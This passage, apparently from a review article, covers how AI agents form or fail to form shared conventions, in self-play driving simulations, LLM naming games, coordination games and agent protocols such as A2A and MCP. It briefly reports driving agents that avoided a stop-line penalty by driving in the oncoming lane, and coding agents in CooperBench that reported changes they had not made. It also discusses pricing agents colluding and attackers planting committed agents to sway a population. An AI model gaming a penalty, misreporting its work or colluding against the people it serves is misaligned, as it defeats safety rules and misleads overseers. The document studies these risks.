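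Gigaflow is an exception among these experiments because the other cars in the benchmarks came from other developers. But those cars ran simple programs, none of which had learned a convention of its own. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues treat the gridlocks in CARLA as a limitation of the benchmark, but for a passenger, a jam with another developer's car is a failure whichever program caused it.

The 17.5-year figure comes from copies that were all set to drive cautiously, without the random disturbances used in training. It shows that the learned rules work together very well within one population, but not how well they would work with another company's rules.

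### Yielding without the yield sign

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar method on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put the software in a real car. Their experiment was much smaller. The model they studied more, of two, had 57 years of simulated driving. On three sets of CARLA routes, their models scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow.

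Their most useful test looked at which car goes first. They built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both kept a constant speed. A line on the side road marked where its driver should give way. Both cars ran the trained policy, and they never collided. But in 59% of the scenes, the car on the main road let the other go first, the reverse of the traffic rule. When the researchers hid the line, the order changed in only one scene.

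The cars had therefore learned to coordinate without using the sign that human drivers rely on. They had little reason to use it, because the reward included no penalty for crossing the line. They also had perfect information about the other vehicles they observed. If Pal and colleagues are right that noisy perception makes signals useful, having perfect information may have removed another reason to learn the rule.

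By a rough calculation, two cars from different training runs could make conflicting choices almost half the time. This assumes that each run picks the main-road car to yield in 59% of scenes and that the runs choose independently. Both cars would then yield in 24% of scenes, and both would go in another 24%. The real figure would probably be lower, because runs with the same reward and physics are likely to agree more often than chance, and the cars can adjust as they approach. Sisask and colleagues did not test cars from different runs together.

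Their CARLA results include meetings with another developer's cars, and one kind of failure resembles the robotaxi standoff in Austin. The trained car pulled out to pass a vehicle while another came towards it. The trained car and the oncoming vehicle both braked in time, but then neither moved. Two of the 15 collisions with other vehicles happened because the trained car did not yield at a four-way stop. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other cars' cooperation.

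Explicit penalties also had gaps. A car lost points for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. Some cars learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane.

### Keeping self-play close to human driving

A developer can steer self-play towards the rules people already use. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for differing from the imitator. The training program minimises:

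(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × *D*

*D* = sum over actions of τ(*a*) × log[τ(*a*)/π(*a*)]

Here τ(*a*) is the probability that the imitator takes action *a*, and π(*a*) is the new policy's probability. *D*, the KL divergence, is zero if the two match and grows as they differ more. Suppose the imitator yields at a merge 80% of the time. A policy that yields 50% of the time has a *D* of 0.19, and one that yields 10% has a *D* of 1.36. The penalty therefore discourages large departures from the imitator's behavior much more than small ones. The weight λ was only 0.06, so the policy could still avoid copying the imitator's mistakes, such as driving off the road.

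The idea is close to Lerer and Peysakhovich's method of adding a few observations to self-play, but here the imitator guides the new policy in every situation the policy reaches, including ones that are not in the recordings.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used the same approach with about 63 years of simulated driving and again 30 minutes of recordings. Both studies tested the policies with copies of themselves and with "replayed" drivers, which follow the paths of real road users. The table shows how often a car collided in scenes not used in training.

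| Training | Collisions with copies | Collisions with replayed drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, 2024 | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with penalty, 2024 | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Self-play, 2026 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Self-play with penalty, 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The two studies used different simulators and chose the test car differently, so only rows from the same year are comparable. In the 2026 study, the clearer gain was in collisions that the test car caused, which fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. They were also less severe, with the share that changed a car's speed by more than 15 mph falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the car left the road slightly more often, and in 200 especially difficult scenes it still caused a collision 2.1 to 2.8% of the time.

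Just 3 hours of recordings was enough to reduce the total collision rate with replayed drivers to 1.6%. With 10 minutes, the rate rose to 3.9%, above that of plain self-play.

### Replayed drivers cannot yield

A replayed driver follows its recorded path whatever the test car does. As Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge, it cannot brake for the test car, wave it through or get into a standoff with it. Some collisions are therefore unavoidable, because a replayed car may drive into the test car from behind. Replay can also make the test easier, because the recorded traffic usually got past the original car safely, so a policy that reaches the same places at the same times has little to avoid.

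The penalty makes policies keep to the recorded pace. In the 2026 study, cars took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene with the penalty and 3.8 seconds without it. Part of the gain may come from matching the recorded timing instead of coordinating better, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation because collisions with copies also fell.

Both studies took their driving examples from the Waymo vehicle that recorded each scene, because its path was the most accurate. They describe this as human driving, but the vehicle was automated and may have driven itself some of the time. If rival makers used the same recordings, their cars might become more compatible with one another even if the examples weren't typical of human driving.

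Neither study paired policies from separate training runs. In 2024, Cornelisse and Vinitsky listed cross-play between runs as future work. In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues used "cross-play" for a different test, one with recordings. Lerer and Peysakhovich's small traffic game is still the clearest case here of learned drivers meeting drivers from another run.

This test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could repeat the 2026 training with a new random seed and put one car from each run in the scenes that Sisask and colleagues built. Doing this with and without the human data would show whether the penalty leads separate runs to the same rule. It would be a more direct test than replays, because both cars could react.

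### Other work in 2026

Several groups are extending self-play to more realistic driving. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with its own way of moving, whereas Gigaflow used the same basic physics for all three. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains from images instead of exact lists of objects and positions. Using images brings back some of the uncertainty that may make road rules useful.

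*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving agent to a new city through self-play on that city's map. A map can show lanes and junctions, but not whether local drivers let one another in at a merge. The agent could match such customs only by chance or by carrying them over from the first city.

More self-play does not always help. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that trained as a single car with one that also controlled up to ten of its neighbours. The self-play version received twice as many training updates but did not perform consistently better across six evaluations. Better coordination may not improve scores on a benchmark where the other cars behave simply.

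### Adding messages between the cars

Radio messages could reduce the need to guess. Pal and colleagues let each car send a one-bit signal to the car behind it. When sensors were noisier, the signal became more closely tied to the sender's direction. But its meaning emerged during training, so a car from another training run might interpret it as the opposite.

In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by specifying what the messages contain, such as position and speed. They trained policies in simulation, then ran them on physical one-tenth-scale cars that exchanged vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) messages over Wi-Fi five times a second. A separate safety filter checked each command and changed any that might cause a collision.

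They tested the cars on a three-lane road and a two-lane oval, with zero, one or two obstacles. The table compares versions with the same filter and basic controller.

| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, three-lane road (0, 1, 2 obstacles) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Collisions, oval (0, 1, 2 obstacles) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Commands the safety filter changed | 11.4% | 18.7% |

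With messages, the cars also finished 7 to 12% sooner. The filter intervened less often, which suggests that the cars chose safer actions in the first place. Four collisions are too few to measure the effect on safety precisely, but the filter seems to have mattered more than the messages, since a version with messages but no filter had one to three collisions in every setting.

Message delays also matter. Messages took 10 to 20 milliseconds to arrive over the laboratory Wi-Fi, but Smith and colleagues expect 50 to 200 milliseconds on real roads, so they trained the cars with varying delays. Cars trained without delays had up to two collisions in the same tests, even with the filter.

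One team trained all the policies, so these cars never met a rival's.

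## Language-model agents from different developers

The driving agents in these experiments needed long training to develop a convention. Language-model agents can develop one while they interact, because each can read a short record of its recent meetings and adjust its next choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025).

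### Agreeing on a letter

In the naming game, two randomly paired agents each pick a letter from the same list of ten. Each gains 100 points if they match and loses 50 if they don't, so agents choosing at random would each lose an average of 35 points per meeting. Each agent's instructions include the choices and points from its last five meetings and the goal of maximising its own score, but nothing about a wider population. There is no reward for agreement across the group.

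Most of the populations had 24 agents, all copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama, Meta's open model. With every model, the agents in each population settled on a single letter. All the models except Llama 2, the oldest, did so by about round 15. The number of meetings in a round grows with the population. Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents agreed at a similar speed.

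### A preference that no single agent has

Although the game treats all letters alike, agents that could choose from the whole alphabet always settled on A, because most picked it on their first move. When the only choices were Q and M, agents showed no measurable preference on their first move, yet their populations settled on M more often than Q.

| Model | Populations that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
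|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 42% | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |

The bias came from how agents responded to their first few meetings. After one meeting, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated a letter that had matched and dropped one that had not. By the third meeting, agents no longer treated the two letters equally. An agent that had played M, then Q, and failed both times chose M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q, then M, and failed both times chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this built up until the whole population used M.

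The evidence for Claude is weaker, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. For the Llama models, a developer who tested only a single agent's first move would miss the bias.

A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), studied larger populations. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) summarises the results for four models and eleven pairs of words. Interaction could strengthen an agent's preference, create one or reverse it. For the largest groups, the researchers simulated agents that chose words using probabilities measured from the real models. Above a certain size, every population that agreed settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

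If two companies each ran a large population of their own model, each population might therefore settle on a predictable convention, and the two conventions could differ. Running the populations again would not remove the difference, because chance would no longer affect the outcome.

### Overturning a convention

The last two columns of the table come from a test of how stable a convention is. Flint Ashery and colleagues started with a population that had agreed on one letter, then added "committed" agents that always played the other. In an earlier experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% could change a group's convention. The share needed varied widely between models. One committed agent among 48 could move a Llama 3 population from Q to M, although this result comes from only three runs. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 populations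 kept M until two thirds of the agents played Q.

An attacker who controlled a few agents could exploit this, most easily by pushing a population towards a convention it already favoured. A company could have the same effect unintentionally if it hard-coded its own convention while other companies' agents adapted, because its agents would act like a committed minority.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with 12 open models and tested committed minorities of 10 to 40% on nine of them. Two models changed convention at 20%, two at 30% and three at 40%, while two never changed. The 25% figure for people is therefore a poor guide to language models.

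### Did the models already know the game?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the naming game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. They also considered agreement trivial, because agents simply keep a name that has worked.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that knowing the game does not tell an agent which name the group will adopt. When they asked the models about the instructions, every model said it was playing against one partner, whereas most research on the naming game involves large groups. If each agent had kept its first successful name, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would never have agreed. Committed minorities would also have failed if the agents had been following a fixed script.

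The reply is persuasive about the collective bias and the minorities, but less persuasive about agreement itself, since a model could have learned from ordinary text to repeat what works and otherwise copy its partner. Young's simulated drivers reached a convention with a rule about as simple. The origin of the habit matters little, though, to a developer who wants agents to agree.

A more serious problem is that copies of one model share the same preferences. For ten of the 12 models in Bin Tareaf's game, the copies usually agreed on a name, but every agent saw the list of names in the same order. Bin Tareaf then retested eight models with a separately shuffled list for each agent. Copies of seven models still agreed every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Copies of the eighth agreed in two runs out of three and took at least 14 times as long. The shared order had therefore helped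 the copies agree. Bin Tareaf attributes much of the remaining speed to a shared preference for certain names, which agents from different developers might not have.

Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so the order of the letters cannot explain their results.

Small changes in wording also affected whether conventions formed. With Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, agents formed one in 90% of runs when a sentence described their character, but in no runs when a table gave the same description. Two developers are unlikely to word their instructions identically, so even agents based on the same model could behave differently.

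### Mixing models in one population

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put different models in the same naming game. A typical population had eight agents each of a large, a medium and a small model from one family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent's memory had room for 20 labels and began filled with copies of its own model's label, a meaningless five-letter string. When two agents met, one stated a label and the other added it to its memory, with no reward for agreeing.

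In all seven families they tested, the label of the strongest model won most often. With only two models in a population, the larger one won between 67% and 83% of the time. Minegishi and colleagues describe the process with an equation:

growth rate of label *k* = *w*ₖ*x*ₖ − sum of *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ² over all labels *j*

Here *x* is a label's current share of what the agents say, and *w* is the strength of the model that started with it. For Google's Gemma 4 models, the fitted strengths were 3.44 for the large one, 3.19 for the medium and 2.52 for the small. If each label starts with a one-third share, the large model's share initially grows by 13% in the time it takes to renew an agent's memory, while the medium model's grows by 5% and the small model's shrinks by 18%. A label's growth rate tends to rise with its share, so a small early lead can decide the outcome.

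The likely reason is that larger models more strongly repeat whichever label is most common in their memory, and the other labels they encounter change their output less. The equation fits the runs moderately well, though the strengths came from the same runs.

One test mixed Gemma 4 with two Qwen models of similar size from another company, Alibaba. Gemma's convention won 39% of the time and the Qwen models' conventions won 36% and 25%, fairly close to an even split. Models from rival companies can therefore reach agreement through repeated meetings, at least when they have the same instructions and list of labels. But when one company's model is much stronger, its convention will probably win, even if another would be just as good or better.

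### Agents that meet only once

Two agents that meet only once may have no chance to adjust to each other, unlike agents in a naming game, which have many. Hayler and colleagues tested models from several companies in nine small coordination games. When the models chose their moves directly, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 often failed in seven of the nine games, even when playing with copies of themselves.

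In the cat-and-dog game, Alice can signal with a light or pay to remove the barrier. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. Without this information, it removed the barrier about 75% of the time. Once told, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light conveyed nothing about the animal.

Some models broke ties by alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German. Two agents that read the same website in different languages could therefore apply the same rule and reach opposite answers.

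Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give all their agents the same short written principle. One version, which told agents to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention, reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. With it, agents consistently removed the barrier in the cat-and-dog game. But the principle made agents too cautious in games where they could have formed a convention during play, and it was much less effective for models that wrote their strategy as code.

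Rival companies would still have to adopt the same text, but that is easier than agreeing in advance on every signal and right-of-way rule.

### Two countries' rules for an ambulance

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tested two driving agents that had learned conflicting conventions. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, one on US rules for making way for emergency vehicles and the other on Indian rules. The first learned to pull over to the right and the second to the left.

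In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described the scene in words, and each model chose a move such as "move to right lane". A run counted as a failure if the two moves blocked the ambulance.

The US and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while two copies of GPT-3.5 without the extra training failed in two of 40 (5%). The extra training could itself have made the models worse drivers, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the mismatch. Pairing two US models or two Indian models would have been a better comparison, but Hammond and colleagues do not report any such runs. The mismatch is still the most likely cause, since following the two rules sends the cars to opposite sides.

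This conflict would be easy to prevent on a real road, because a car can determine which country it is in and apply that country's rule, but unwritten customs are harder to look up. The experiment also shows that agents sharing a base model can still be incompatible. Both drivers started as the same OpenAI model, and the extra training made them conflict.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

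The ambulance test illustrates one of three kinds of failure that Hammond and colleagues distinguish:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different but overlapping goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

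Robotaxis could produce miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two cars that block each other on a narrow street are mostly miscoordinating, because both lose far more from the jam than either could gain by going first. Conflict would result if a company programmed its cars to push into gaps to save a few seconds at others' expense. If rival companies' pricing software learned to keep fares high, that would be collusion.

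Miscoordination, conflict and collusion need different remedies. A shared rule can be enough to fix miscoordination, but agents in conflict may also need a reason to follow it. In collusion, the coordination itself is harmful, and a channel that lets rival agents decide who goes first could also help them agree on a price.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, while conflict and collusion may get worse. The evidence on miscoordination is mixed so far. Programs written by the newest models coordinate well in Overcooked and Yokai. But in the cat-and-dog game, Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than the older GPT-5.2, and some small models played it better than much larger ones. More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 but hurt some smaller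 models.

Developers mostly test AI systems alone. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues recommend also testing them together and checking how well simulations match real use. They also call for secure protocols between agents and ways to make agents' behaviour more transparent to one another. Courts and regulators will need a way to decide who is liable when no single system caused a harm, and the rules for automated trading in financial markets may offer lessons.

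### Promises in a shared codebase

Agents that share a goal and can communicate can still fail to coordinate. *CooperBench* (2026) studied coding agents that worked on the same software and then merged their changes. In some cases, both agents explained their plans clearly, but the merge failed because they did not account for each other's plans. In others, an agent confidently reported a change it had not made.

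Suppose agent A promises to add a "currency" setting to a payment function, and agent B writes code that uses it. B cannot see A's work in progress, so it has to trust the promise. If A never adds the setting, B's code breaks after the merge, even though B did everything correctly.

*AECP* (2026) proposes recording such commitments and checking each agent's work against them. Similarly, a car using the lane-change protocol waits for the gap to open before moving over. The check is harder in software because code can contain the promised setting and still handle it wrongly.

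Better messages alone may not make agents coordinate well. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis of seven systems in which several agents divided up a task. Across more than 200 tasks, these systems often did little better than a single agent. Changing the prompts or protocols did not fix the failures, which needed deeper changes such as better reasoning about what other agents know and intend.

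### What the agent protocols standardise

Two open protocols now cover much of the communication between agents and other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, connects an agent to tools and data, such as a calendar or a database. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google created, connects agents to one another.

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant's agent that urgently needs to buy ingredients. The agent reads the restaurant's stock records through MCP and uses A2A to get prices and delivery times from suppliers' agents. Two other protocols handle the purchase, UCP for checkout and AP2 for payment.

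| What A2A standardises | How it works |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Each agent publishes an "agent card", which describes what it can do and how to reach it |
| Message format | Agents exchange text, files and data in a common structure |
| Task state | Each task has a status, such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "failed" |

These features let agents from different companies exchange work without a custom connection for each pair, but they do not define the agents' obligations to each other. Suppose two restaurants' agents ask a supplier for its last crate of fish, and the supplier's agent marks both tasks as "working". A2A does not specify whether that status reserves the crate, which restaurant has priority, or how long a quoted price is binding.

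The supplier can settle this dispute alone because it owns the fish and can serve the first order it receives. It then acts as a dispatcher, like the central controller in a warehouse. The gap matters more when no single party controls what the agents share. If two companies' coding agents both need to change the same file, each may report that it is waiting for the other, and both reports will be valid A2A messages. Like cars that exchange standard messages, the agents could negotiate but would still need a rule for when negotiation fails.

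The companies also decide what a commitment means. One agent may report a task as "completed" when it has written the code, and another only when the code has passed its tests. MCP doesn't define these meanings, because it covers an agent's access to tools. If two agents use the same database through MCP, the database may lock a record while one of them edits it. That lock is a rule of the database, and it doesn't determine whose edit should come first.

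### The bodies behind the protocols

The same foundation now hosts the main protocols. Google's A2A moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025). That December the Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation, whose founding contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI included MCP. A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026.

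Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A and that companies already use it in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. The Linux Foundation describes the A2A specification as stable. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) notes that open standards could make it easier to combine agents and tools from different providers. Broad support makes it more likely that two agents can communicate, but the number of backers is not evidence of how well their agents coordinate.

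The US standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST warns that if agents aren't reliable and can't work together, the market could fragment and fewer people would adopt them. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative aims to support industry-led standards, encourage open-source protocols, and advance research on agents' security and identity.

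According to the compliance website Captain Compliance, NIST's first two consultations were on security, with responses due in March, and on identity and authorisation, with responses due in April. NIST also planned meetings with individual industries from April. Work on identity can help an agent verify which company it is dealing with and what that company has authorised. It could also supply the verified identity numbers that a tie-break rule needs.
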